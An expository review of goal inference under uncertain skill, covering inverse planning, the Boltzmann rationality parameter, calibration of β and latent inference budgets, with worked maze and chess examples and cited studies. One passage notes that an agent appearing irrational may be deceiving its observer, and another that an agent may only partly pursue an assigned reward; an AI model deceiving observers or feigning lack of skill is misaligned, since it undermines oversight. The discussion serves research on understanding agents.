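# Inferring an agent's goal and skill together from its behaviour

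## Why inferring a goal requires a model of skill

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions and the circumstances in which it took them. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists study goal inference as part of ordinary social understanding. Computer scientists call it goal recognition when the observer picks one goal from a list, and inverse reinforcement learning when the observer tries to recover a numerical description of what the agent values. Much of the interest in goal inference comes from its use in prediction. Bellot, Richens and Everitt note in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that if an AI system behaves as if it had a certain goal, an observer can predict its behaviour in new situations, including ones that nobody can test thoroughly beforehand.

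Agents also make mistakes, and a mistake can look deliberate. A chess player who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it has usually overlooked a threat, but a player who wants to lose might make the same move. To tell the two apart, an observer needs some idea of how good the player is.

### Inverse planning

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each situation. A *reward function*, written R, assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. A *Markov decision process* combines the reward with a description of the world: the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the effect of each action on the state. In golf, for example, the state includes the position of the ball, an action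 is a choice of club and shot, each stroke subtracts one point from the reward, and the result of a difficult shot is uncertain. A planner can use the reward and the description of the world to compute a good policy.

Goal inference works backwards from the actions to the reward. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the procedure as a model of how people understand one another. The observer begins with a set of *goal hypotheses*, candidate accounts of what the agent is after, each written as a reward function or as a parameter θ that picks one out. For every hypothesis the observer builds a *surrogate policy*, a stand-in model that predicts how an agent with that goal would act. The probability that a surrogate policy gives to the observed behaviour is the *likelihood* of its goal. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a *prior*,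 the probability the goal had before the agent moved:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. The likelihood of a sequence of actions is a product with one factor per action, so small differences between surrogates compound quickly.

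Baker and colleagues compared this calculation with human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three lettered goals and a wall, and rated how likely each goal was at several points along the way. While the dot followed a shortest route to both A and B, people divided their belief between the two. Once it had rounded the wall and stepped towards one of them, they mostly settled on that goal. The model closely reproduced these shifts. It already allowed for some error in the agent's choices through a *rationality parameter*, β. Choices are random when β is zero and become nearly optimal when it is large.

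What an observer infers about a person's goal depends on how much error the observer allows for. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns, and runs the other way. If the observer considers only fixed destinations, the only available explanation is that she is pursuing hers erratically, with a low β. If the observer also considers changes of mind, or errands such as posting a letter, the turn can count as evidence about her goals. An observer who expects people to walk efficiently will lean towards a change of goal, while one who expects them to wander will infer little from the turn. People seem to allow for some error without being prompted. In a treasure-hunt game in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), players who could watch another character before moving often watched for a step or two longer than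 an inverse-planning model recommended. The researchers suggest that the players were allowing for the chance that the character's last move was a mistake.

### Capability mismatch

A *capability mismatch* is a difference in competence between the surrogate policy and the agent under study. It arises easily because the convenient way to build a surrogate is to compute or train a good policy for each candidate goal, and the agent may be more or less competent than that policy.

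In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) measured how much worse a goal recogniser performs when the agent acts inefficiently. They tested an existing recogniser that learns how valuable every action is for each candidate goal in a small grid, then picks the goal whose values best match the observed path. With six candidates and the first 30% of the path visible, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.87 when the agent took shortest paths and 0.57 when the agent made needless turns before each step. Models trained to imitate the agent's own inefficient paths scored 0.84 on the same task. However, this training needs recordings of the agent pursuing each candidate goal, labelled with that goal, and an observer trying to infer what an unfamiliar agent wants will seldom have them.

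The direction of the mismatch also matters. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) inferred agents' goals in a maze of doors, keys and gems, modelling each agent as a planner that searches only up to a limit. Three quarters of the way through a run, the method ranked the true goal first in 73% of cases when the agent's limits matched the model's, 53% when the agent gave up searching much sooner, and 80% when the agent was optimal. The paper attributes part of the drop to 53% to the hasty agents' near-random behaviour, which reveals little under any model, rather than to mismatch.

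A single correction for the agent's general level of skill may not be enough, since competence varies with the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a marked square on a grid. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide, but 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. It made no errors on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. The instruction was the same throughout. An observer who assumed near-perfect skill after seeing the open grids would be unable to explain about a third of the moves in the densest mazes, and might look for another destination that the model preferred.

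*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a very small error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under additional conditions on the model, however, small modelling errors lead only to small errors in the inferred reward.

### Inferring goal and skill together

The remedy that concerns us is to stop fixing the agent's competence in advance. A *skill variable* is a parameter that describes how well an agent pursues whatever goal it has. The observer now builds one surrogate policy for each pair of goal and skill, and Bayes' rule applies to the pairs:

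P(goal, skill | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal, skill) × P(goal, skill)

This is *joint inference*: one probability distribution over both unknowns. An observer who cares only about the goal adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that share it, a step that statisticians call marginalising over skill:

P(goal | behaviour) = Σ P(goal, skill | behaviour), summed over all skill levels

A goal can remain plausible even if an expert pursuing it would have acted differently, provided that a novice pursuing it might have acted as the agent did and the agent could well have been a novice.

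The same method can infer skill when the goal is held fixed. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers what a robot is physically able to do by scoring each candidate capability on how well it predicts the actions of the robot and of the partner who adapts to it. Joint inference is harder because neither the goal nor the skill is known, so a poor result may come from an agent that cannot do better or from one that is not really pursuing the goal in question. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found both causes. Most of the language models tested could estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but did it much worse as one step in building a tower, often because they took too few measurements.

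### A maze with two exits

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a maze in which a lack of skill looks like a preference. An agent can head for an orange target or a blue one. It goes to orange when both are easy to find, but to blue when finding orange takes a harder search, even though the best route to orange is no longer than before.

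Suppose the targets are a blue exit and an orange exit, and every agent gets something from either one but prefers one of them. Of the exits it can find, an agent heads for the one it prefers 90% of the time, and leaves through the other by mistake 10% of the time. In the hard layout, only a deep planner, one that looks many steps ahead, finds the way to the orange exit. The observer watches ten runs in this layout, and the agent leaves by the blue exit in nine of them.

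Suppose first that all the observer's surrogates plan deeply. If the agent wants blue, the probability of this record is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If it wants orange, the probability is 0.1⁹ × 0.9, or less than one in a billion. The ratio is 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1, in favour of "wants blue".

Suppose the observer also considers shallow planners, with a prior of 1/4 on each of the four pairs of goal and planning depth. In this layout, a shallow planner that wants orange does not find the orange exit. It heads for blue nine times in ten, as an agent that wants blue would. Three of the four pairs therefore give the record the same probability, 0.039, and only the deep planner that wants orange is effectively ruled out. Two of the three remaining pairs want blue, so the probability that the agent wants blue is about 2/3. A thousand more runs in the hard layout would leave it at about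 2/3, because the three pairs make the same predictions for every run.

The observer then moves the agent to an easy layout, where any planner sees both exits, and the agent goes to orange in nine of ten runs. Both pairs in which the agent wants blue now fit the data very poorly. So does the pair in which it wants orange and plans deeply, which fits the easy layout but had already failed in the hard one. The evidence favours "wants orange, plans shallowly" over each of the other three pairs by about 43 million to 1.

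| Goal and depth | Chance of blue exit, hard layout | Chance of blue exit, easy layout | Posterior after hard layout | Posterior after both layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants blue, plans deeply | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 1/3 | about 1 in 43 million |
| Wants blue, plans shallowly | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 1/3 | about 1 in 43 million |
| Wants orange, plans deeply | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 1 in 129 million | about 1 in 43 million |
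| Wants orange, plans shallowly | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 1/3 | nearly 1 |

For the observer who considers only deep planners, the full record leaves the two goals equally probable, because the nine blue exits in one layout cancel the nine orange exits in the other.

The first benefit of the skill variable is that it prevents false certainty about the goal. The odds of 43 million to 1 in favour of blue came less from the ten runs than from the assumption that shallow planning was impossible. If the observer gives shallow planning the same prior probability s for every goal, the hard layout favours blue by only about 1/s to 1, unless s is very small. A 1% chance of shallow planning reduces the odds from 43 million to 1 to about 100 to 1.

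Inferring skill as well as the goal requires more evidence. Runs that seemed to settle the goal no longer do, so the observer has to find a second situation in which the remaining pairs of goal and skill predict different behaviour. That situation has to be chosen carefully. If the orange route in the hard layout had also been longer, an agent that wanted orange but disliked walking would have behaved the same way without lacking skill. The inference also assumes that the agent's goal and depth stay the same across layouts. A suitable second situation may not exist, since there are proofs that in some settings goal and skill are not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited behaviour of the given kind would not determine them. When the evidence leaves the goal or skill uncertain, the observer should report that uncertainty. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a method for inferring a language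 model's reward from its outputs, takes this approach and treats a wide posterior as a sign that many different rewards fit what the model did.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) demonstrates this misreading with simulated agents. One agent in a grid could plan only a few steps ahead, so it went for a nearby reward instead of one further off. An observer who modelled it as a far-sighted planner with some random noise would conclude that the near reward was worth nearly as much as the far one, or more. Across a range of randomly generated problems, applying this noisy model to agents with systematic biases harmed inference so much that the observer could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of limitation usually helped a great deal, even when its exact degree was wrong. This suggests that skill variables can be useful even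 though they will be approximate.

The opposite danger is *absorption*, where the skill variable accounts for behaviour that comes from a different goal. Arghal and colleagues found an ambiguous case when they put a key that opened nothing into some of their grids. The language model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Those moves could be put down to clumsiness if the allowance for it were generous enough, but clumsiness wouldn't explain why they favoured the key. The researchers conjecture that associations from training, where keys in games usually mean progress, were competing with the goal in the instructions.

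### Three forms of skill variable

Researchers have built skill into the surrogate policy in three main ways. The oldest treats lack of skill as randomness in the agent's choices, which the observer estimates by fitting β. This only partly helps in the two-exit maze. An agent that wants orange but chooses completely at random leaves by the blue exit only half the time, so nine blue exits in ten still favour the wrong goal, by about 40 to 1 when β is fitted separately for each goal.

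Limits on computation fit the maze example better. Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budget model represents skill as an *inference budget*, the amount of search an agent does before it acts, and infers it jointly with the goal. An agent with a small budget makes systematic errors because it reliably misses whatever lies beyond its search.

An observer can also estimate an agent's skill from information other than the behaviour they are trying to explain. For example, a chess player's Elo rating summarises their past results, and a *rating-conditioned predictor* uses that rating and the board position to predict the player's next move.

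## Choice noise as the measure of skill

The usual way to model an imperfect agent is to let it choose at random, with a bias towards better actions. The observer first needs a value for each action. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The *Boltzmann model* turns these values into a surrogate policy:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

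The observer computes exp(β Q) for every available action and divides each result by their sum to get action probabilities that add up to 1. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly a difference in value affects the choice.

The rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, adding a sandwich to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. Each option then has a fixed positive weight, and the diner picks it in proportion to that weight. The Boltzmann model uses exp(β Q) as the weight. With two options it becomes

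P(a over b) = σ(β × [Q(a) − Q(b)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952.

The first inverse reinforcement learning methods assumed that the demonstrator acted optimally, which is equivalent to an infinite β. Under this assumption, a single wrong move has probability zero given the true goal, so it permanently rules that goal out. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* how several research groups, with different motivations, moved to the Boltzmann model at about the same time. The Boltzmann model is now also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers from a language model and a program infers a reward from their choices.

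The table shows two actions whose values differ by 1 or 2 points. The last column shows how strongly a single choice counts as evidence between two goals when the chosen action is 1 point better under one goal and 1 point worse under the other.

| β | Chance of the better action, values 1 apart | Chance of the better action, values 2 apart | Odds in favour of the goal that the choice suits |
|---|---|---|---|
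| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 20 to 1 |

If an observer sets β at 3, a few mistakes by the agent are enough to convince it of the wrong goal, while at 0.1 it would learn almost nothing from a few choices. β therefore describes the agent and also determines how much weight the observer gives each action.

β describes something narrower than everyday skill. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats it as an index of how consistent a person's decisions are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the Boltzmann model describes an inability to optimise a reward, not learning or exploration. A model of an agent that improves with practice needs either a β that rises or value estimates that change over time.

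### Assuming a constant

Many researchers avoid the question of what β should be. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left β out, which sets it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a fixed β as typical of RLHF in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods still require their designers to specify β.

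The harm from assuming the wrong constant depends on the direction of the error. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person always picks a best option, the true reward stays among the best-fitting rewards whatever β the observer assumes. A low β then leaves the observer less certain than necessary but does not push the best estimate away from the truth. But if the person picks an option worth d less than the best, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−βd). For a shortfall of 1 point, that limit is 0.37 if the observer assumes a β of 1 and 0.00005 if the assumed β is 10. A high β also concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards, which makes the observer more confident in a wrong estimate.

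*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same asymmetry in small grid worlds with demonstrators ranging from random to optimal. Slightly underestimating β was less harmful than overestimating it, although the effect also depended on the amount of data.

A low guess for β is still a problem for an observer who wants to know the goal itself. Ghosal and colleagues found that a low β did little harm to how well an agent would perform by following the inferred reward, but did worse when they compared the inferred reward with the true one number by number. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in a given grid, so good performance there is weak evidence that the observer has found the right goal.

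### Calibrating β on a known reward

An observer can measure β before trying to infer anything about the goal. The method is to give the person a known reward, r′, and ask them to act as though it were their own. Because the goal is no longer in doubt, any errors must come from the choice process. The estimate is the β that maximises the sum, over all the person's choices, of

β r′(c) − log Σ exp(β r′(k))

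Here c is the option the person chose, and the inner sum runs over every option k open to them. The expression is the logarithm of the Boltzmann probability of the choice. At the best-fitting β, the average score the model predicts equals the average score the person achieved. The observer then holds β fixed and uses it to interpret behaviour under an unknown reward.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with three kinds of feedback:

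- In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid and chooses an action at each step.
- In a comparison, the person chooses the better of two complete routes.
- In an emergency stop, the person watches a robot follow a route and chooses when to halt it.

The simulations used 10 × 10 grids with tiles in four colours. A reward function assigned a value to each colour, and the observer considered 1,000 candidate functions. To calibrate, the observer estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, with an average error of about 0.05. It then tried to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The calibrated observer did about as well as one that knew the true β. An observer that assumed a β of 1 did much worse when the simulated person's feedback was very noisy.

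Calibration also helped with some systematic errors. In one test, the simulated person was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a route. With β set to 1, acting on the inferred reward lost 37% of the achievable gain over random behaviour. The loss fell to 11% with a calibrated β and 5% when the observer knew the exact biases (standard errors were around 10 percentage points). Calibration did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Their best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on a known reward was a poor guide to an unknown one. A stable β wasn't sufficient either. Extremely short-sighted people had nearly the same β under every reward, but almost all the candidate rewards explained their behaviour equally well.

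The researchers also ran a small study with seven people. They deliberately made the demonstrations awkward by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the player pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. Each participant worked under five known rewards, and the researchers used four to calibrate β and tried to infer the fifth. Compared with assuming a β of 1, calibration improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. Calibration helped most clearly when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

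The last result reflects a second use of β, predicting how much a question will reveal. A very noisy demonstrator can do many uninformative things, while a comparison has only two possible answers. In the simulations, the observer learned more from comparisons when β was low and more from demonstrations when β was high, even when β was the same for both.

Calibration assumes that the agent will pursue the goal it is assigned. Participants who can see a score on the screen probably will. An agent whose goals are in doubt might only partly pursue the assigned reward, and the estimate of β would then reflect its lack of interest as well as its lack of skill.

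### Inferring β together with the goal

If calibration is impossible, the observer can treat β as a second unknown. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, in which the observer fits β to ordinary behaviour by averaging over the possible rewards. In the simplest version, the observer applies joint inference to a grid of candidate goals and β values.

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right ten times and goes left seven times. Left is worth 1 point more than right under goal A and 1 point less under goal B. An observer who fixes β at 3 multiplies the odds of A over B by 20 for each left and divides them by 20 for each right, and ends up favouring A by about 160,000 to 1. Now suppose β could be 0.1, 1 or 3, with equal prior probability.

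| β | Likelihood if the goal is A | Likelihood if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00118 | 0.00079 |
| 1 | 0.00217 | 0.00004 |
| 3 | 0.00008 | less than 0.000000001 |
| Total | 0.00343 | 0.00083 |

The odds in favour of A fall to about 4 to 1. An agent with a β of 3 would almost always choose the same side, whichever goal it had, so seven lefts and three rights are unlikely at that value, and it keeps only about 2% of the posterior. The observer uses the agent's inconsistency to judge how strongly its choices indicate its goal.

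However, the grid can detect only inconsistency. As in the two-exit maze, an agent that wanted B but made the same mistake every time would look like a consistent agent that wanted A. The estimate of rationality also depends on the units of reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards and rationality together in competitive games, notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant and reducing rationality to match leaves every prediction unchanged.

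Recent work models other kinds of imperfection alongside β. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies language models in three games that set private gain against the common good. It represents goals as weights on the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It represents skill with decision precision, which plays the role of β, and with parameters for discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and choosing without regard to value. It includes these extra parameters because apparent selfishness may come from a failure to plan. Fitting goals and skill together predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a model fitted to one game had some success in the others.

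Abels and colleagues could also partly check the inferred goals, because they had instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, with some differences between games and between models. This match is stronger evidence than better prediction alone, since extra parameters can improve predictions without correctly separating the effects of goal and skill.

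### Reading irrationality from the path

Goal recognition systems often need an answer while the agent is still moving, and some estimate the agent's rationality directly from its path so far. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, began with a fault in an influential method by Ramírez and Geffner. For each goal, that method compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed moves with the lowest-cost plan that avoids at least one of them. If Δ is the first plan's cost minus the second's, the goal's score is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). The method then rescales the scores to add up to 1. The original code set β to 1.

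In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent walks efficiently towards the first of three goals, then starts walking in circles. The circling adds the same cost whichever goal the agent has, so it ought to make an observer less sure. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula instead raised the probability of the first goal from 42% to 48% by the agent's tenth visit to the same square. This happens because the 1 in the formula's denominator lowers the leading goal's score more than the others, and this effect fades as all the costs rise.

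Their replacement uses a score of exp(−βΔ) and computes β from a *rationality measure*. For each candidate goal, the observer divides the cost of the best possible path by the cost of the best path that includes the observed moves. The rationality measure is the highest of these ratios. It is 1 if the agent is on an optimal path to at least one candidate goal, and 0.5 if the observed moves at least double the path cost for every goal and exactly double it for one. β is this measure raised to a chosen power, so with a power of 2, a measure of 0.5 gives a β of 0.25.

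With the new formula, the probability of the first goal for the circling agent fell from 98% to 58% on the second visit, 43% on the third and 34% on the tenth, which is almost the same as with no evidence. The new formula was also steadier when an agent zigzagged. With a β of 1, the earlier method gave the third goal a probability of 98% at one point and the first goal more than 99% at a later one. The new formula gave 63% and 60%.

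The adjustment changes only the observer's confidence. Masters and Sardina prove that their formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the earlier one, so it cannot correct an observer who ranks the wrong goal first. The measure also depends on the list of candidate goals, so an agent walking efficiently to an unlisted destination can look irrational. Masters and Sardina suggest using a very low score to flag an agent for closer attention, possibly from a person. A survey, *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), gives further reasons for caution, since an agent that seems irrational may be deceiving the observer, and a program that is still learning may act randomly to explore.

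### A separate β for each person

When many people judge the same things, an observer can compare them with one another. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, study online workers who compare pairs of items, for example two photographs of faces, to say which person is older. The probability that worker s prefers item w to item l is

σ(βₛ × [r(w) − r(l)])

All the workers share one reward r for each item, and each worker has a β between −1 and 1. A value of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 someone who clicks at random, and −1 someone who reliably gives the wrong answer. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates each worker's β by checking whether the items they chose have higher estimated rewards than the items they rejected. It then re-estimates the rewards, giving more weight to reliable workers and reversing the answers of those with a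 negative β. It also recentres and rescales the rewards as it goes, since their scale would otherwise be arbitrary.

This idea predates the algorithm. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, also gave each worker a reliability, but it needed questions with known answers to get started. A 2020 method already used the Boltzmann form.

Giving each worker a separate β helped only a little on ordinary data. With about 250,000 comparisons of faces, Shejole and colleagues' method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a Bradley–Terry model that treats all workers alike. Workers who failed easy questions had already been removed from that dataset, which may have left little to correct. On a smaller set of comparisons of reading difficulty, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%, while Crowd-BT reached 70.0%. The difference became large when the researchers added fake workers to the face data. Even when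 these made up 44% of the workforce, the Boltzmann methods with a separate β for each worker stayed accurate, while the ordinary model became much less accurate.

Estimating a separate β for each person requires enough data on each of them. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) needs less data because it uses one noise level for ratings and another for comparisons, both shared by all evaluators. It therefore treats individual differences as part of the noise. When β is estimated individually, an error of a given size matters most for people who choose almost at random, because their β is near zero and the error bound in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) has the estimated β in its denominator.

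The shared reward allows Shejole and colleagues to separate skill from preference. Assuming a shared reward is reasonable for judgments of age, which have a correct answer. If the workers were judging which of two essays they liked better, the model would treat a difference in goals as a lack of skill. Someone with unusual taste would receive a low β, and someone with exactly the opposite taste would receive a negative β, because reversing the sign of β has the same effect as reversing all the rewards.

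Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that a known cognitive bias influenced the person's answer, and the higher that probability, the lower the β. On data in which three quarters of the simulated preferences favoured the biased answer, models trained with this adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. Because β here depends on which answer the person gave, it acts as a weight on evidence rather than a measure of skill. Its accuracy depends on how well the language model can distinguish a biased answer from an unusual but sincere one.

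### Equal payoffs, unequal difficulty

In all these versions, the predicted error depends only on the values of the options. If two options are equally good, the Boltzmann model gives them the same probability at every β. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who can walk to a grocery by two equally long routes and always takes the one through a park. Setting off in the other direction therefore suggests that the person is going somewhere else, but the Boltzmann model does not account for this. In grid tasks with such habitual routes, a recogniser that turned learned action values into Boltzmann probabilities stayed close to chance, while recognisers that had learned from the agent's past behaviour were nearly perfect.

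The model also does not account for difficulty. Suppose two chess positions each have one winning move and one losing move. The winning move captures an undefended queen in the first position, but begins a long combination that few players would find in the second. The payoffs are the same in both positions, so the model predicts the same error rate. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of chess decisions, distinguishes the effects of the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the decision on error, whereas the model has only β to represent all three.

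Measuring β separately for each kind of task, as Ghosal and colleagues did for demonstrations and comparisons, removes part of the problem, but it does not help when easy and hard decisions occur within the same task. Suppose a player finds the better of two moves 99% of the time in easy positions but only 50% of the time in hard ones, and the better move is always worth 1 point more. Fitting β to equal numbers of easy and hard positions gives about 1.1, which predicts an error rate of roughly 25% everywhere. With nine easy positions for every hard one, the estimate is about 2.8. The estimate therefore depends on the mixture of positions as well as the player. Similarly, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when data do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the model finds the closest approximation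 it allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

The danger for goal inference is greatest when the observer estimates β from easy positions and then watches the player in hard ones. The easy positions give a β of about 4.6. At that value, each error in a hard position counts as 99 to 1 evidence for a goal under which the move the player chose would have been 1 point better than the alternative, even though this player finds the right move in hard positions only half the time.

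## Limits on computation and action as the measure of skill

In the Boltzmann model, the agent knows what each action is worth, and noise affects only its final choice. The model therefore doesn't account for how difficult a problem is. Jacob and colleagues object that this leaves out the computation needed to work out what each action is worth. They instead model the agent as searching for a good action and sometimes stopping before it finds one. The same agent can therefore be reliable on problems that need only a short search but perform poorly when a long one is needed.

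### The latent inference budget model

The model describes agents, or groups of agents, that share one reward function but differ in how much they compute. The budget, b, counts units of computation, such as moves looked ahead or positions examined. Each time agent i has to act, the model assumes the following steps:

1. The agent draws a budget b from its own distribution, p(b | ηᵢ), where the parameters ηᵢ describe how much agent i tends to compute.
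2. It runs a search for b units, using a reward function R with parameters θ.
3. It chooses an action according to what the search has found so far.

The observer sees the action but not the budget, so the probability of an action is an average over all the budgets the agent might have drawn:

P(a|s) = Σ p(b | ηᵢ) × π(a | s, R, b), summed over b

To fit the model, the observer looks for the θ and the set of ηᵢ that best explain all the recorded actions.

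Suppose a chess player looks two moves ahead 70% of the time and six moves ahead the other 30%. In one position, only a six-move search reveals the winning move. The player finds it 90% of the time after the long search and 5% of the time after the short one, so the model predicts a success rate of about 31% (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9). In a position where a two-move search is enough, it predicts 90%. A single β could not produce both rates if the payoffs were the same. If the player does find the hard move, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they searched six moves ahead on that occasion from 30% to 89%.

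The fit averages over the budgets behind individual actions but returns only one best estimate of the reward and of each agent's budget distribution, so it is not quite full joint inference. In a case like the hard layout of the two-exit maze, where several combinations of goal and depth explain the record equally well, it would return one of them without indicating that there were others.

### Anytime algorithms

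Averaging over budgets takes a lot of computation if the observer runs a separate search for each one. If the budget could be any whole number from 1 to 20, scoring a single action would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units of computation.

Jacob and colleagues avoid this by modelling the agent with an *anytime algorithm*, a procedure that can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. They take the idea from Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who wrote about planning under time limits in 1988. Much of the early work concerned how a program should divide its own time. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) explains that anytime algorithms are appealing for this purpose because they make the quality of an answer a function of the time spent on it. Jacob and colleagues use this relationship in reverse, to estimate the time spent from the quality of the actions.

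Their definition requires the algorithm to pass through a series of internal states, each computable from the one before in a fixed amount of time, and the observer must be able to read a choice of action from any of them. A search with a budget of 20 therefore passes through the exact states in which searches with budgets of 1 to 19 would have ended. The observer runs the longest search once, records the action probabilities after every step, and weights them by p(b | ηᵢ). This takes 20 units of computation, no more than evaluating the largest budget alone, whereas running each search separately would take 210.

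A breadth-first search meets this requirement because it examines everything one move away, then everything two moves away, and so on. A depth-first search does not, at least if the budget is a depth, because it may follow one branch for 20 moves before trying any alternative, so it never passes through the result of a complete search to depth 5.

The saving applies only to budgets, because each candidate reward changes the values that guide the search, so the observer has to run the search again for every reward it considers. The observer also has to guess which algorithm resembles the agent's thinking. If the guess is poor, the fitted budget measures how long the observer's algorithm has to run to imitate the agent, which may have little to do with how long the agent thought.

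### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on simulated agents in mazes, people describing colours to each other, and people playing chess online. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The rival model fits choice noise in the first two tasks and an exploration constant in chess.

| Task | Separate fit for each | No search | One fixed budget | Rival model | Fitted budgets |
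|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | agent | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour naming | level of player skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour naming | level of difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess | band of player rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
| Chess | band of opponent rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess | time limit | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

The mazes had five exits, each with its own reward, and the five agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves. An agent considered the squares it could reach within its budget and estimated how promising each one was from the exits' rewards and distances, ignoring walls. It then tended to step towards the most promising one. The observer knew this procedure and had to infer the rewards and the budgets.

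Two things make the large advantage in this task, 44% against 20%, less impressive. Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same model they then fitted, so the result shows that the method can work when its assumptions are exactly right. The alternatives in the table were also all less accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time because an agent had four possible moves.

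The fit identified the five budgets almost perfectly, while the noise model showed no significant difference between an agent that looked 1 move ahead and one that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. Some errors were probably unavoidable, because the agents chose partly at random and even the true parameters would not have predicted every move. But if their conclusion is broadly right, the method measured skill very well and goals less well, under ideal conditions. Jacob and colleagues did not report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, which would be the most useful figure for an observer interested in goals.

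The colour game tests goal inference directly, on human data. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, the target, so that a listener can pick it out. The observer has to infer the target from the speaker's words. The simplest surrogate is a literal listener, who matches words to colours without considering why the speaker chose them. A more sophisticated speaker anticipates the literal listener, and might call a purplish patch "blue" because another patch is more obviously purple. A listener can then anticipate that speaker, and so on. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning.

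Fitted budgets made almost no difference to accuracy. Their lead of 0.1 percentage points over fitted noise amounts to about five rounds in a test set of about 4,700. Fitting a budget to each level of difficulty instead made the model less accurate than both fitted noise and the literal listener. The pattern was the same for predictions of which colour the listener would pick. The budget model was ahead with players grouped by skill (83.1% against 82.3%) and behind with rounds grouped by difficulty (82.1% against 82.7%).

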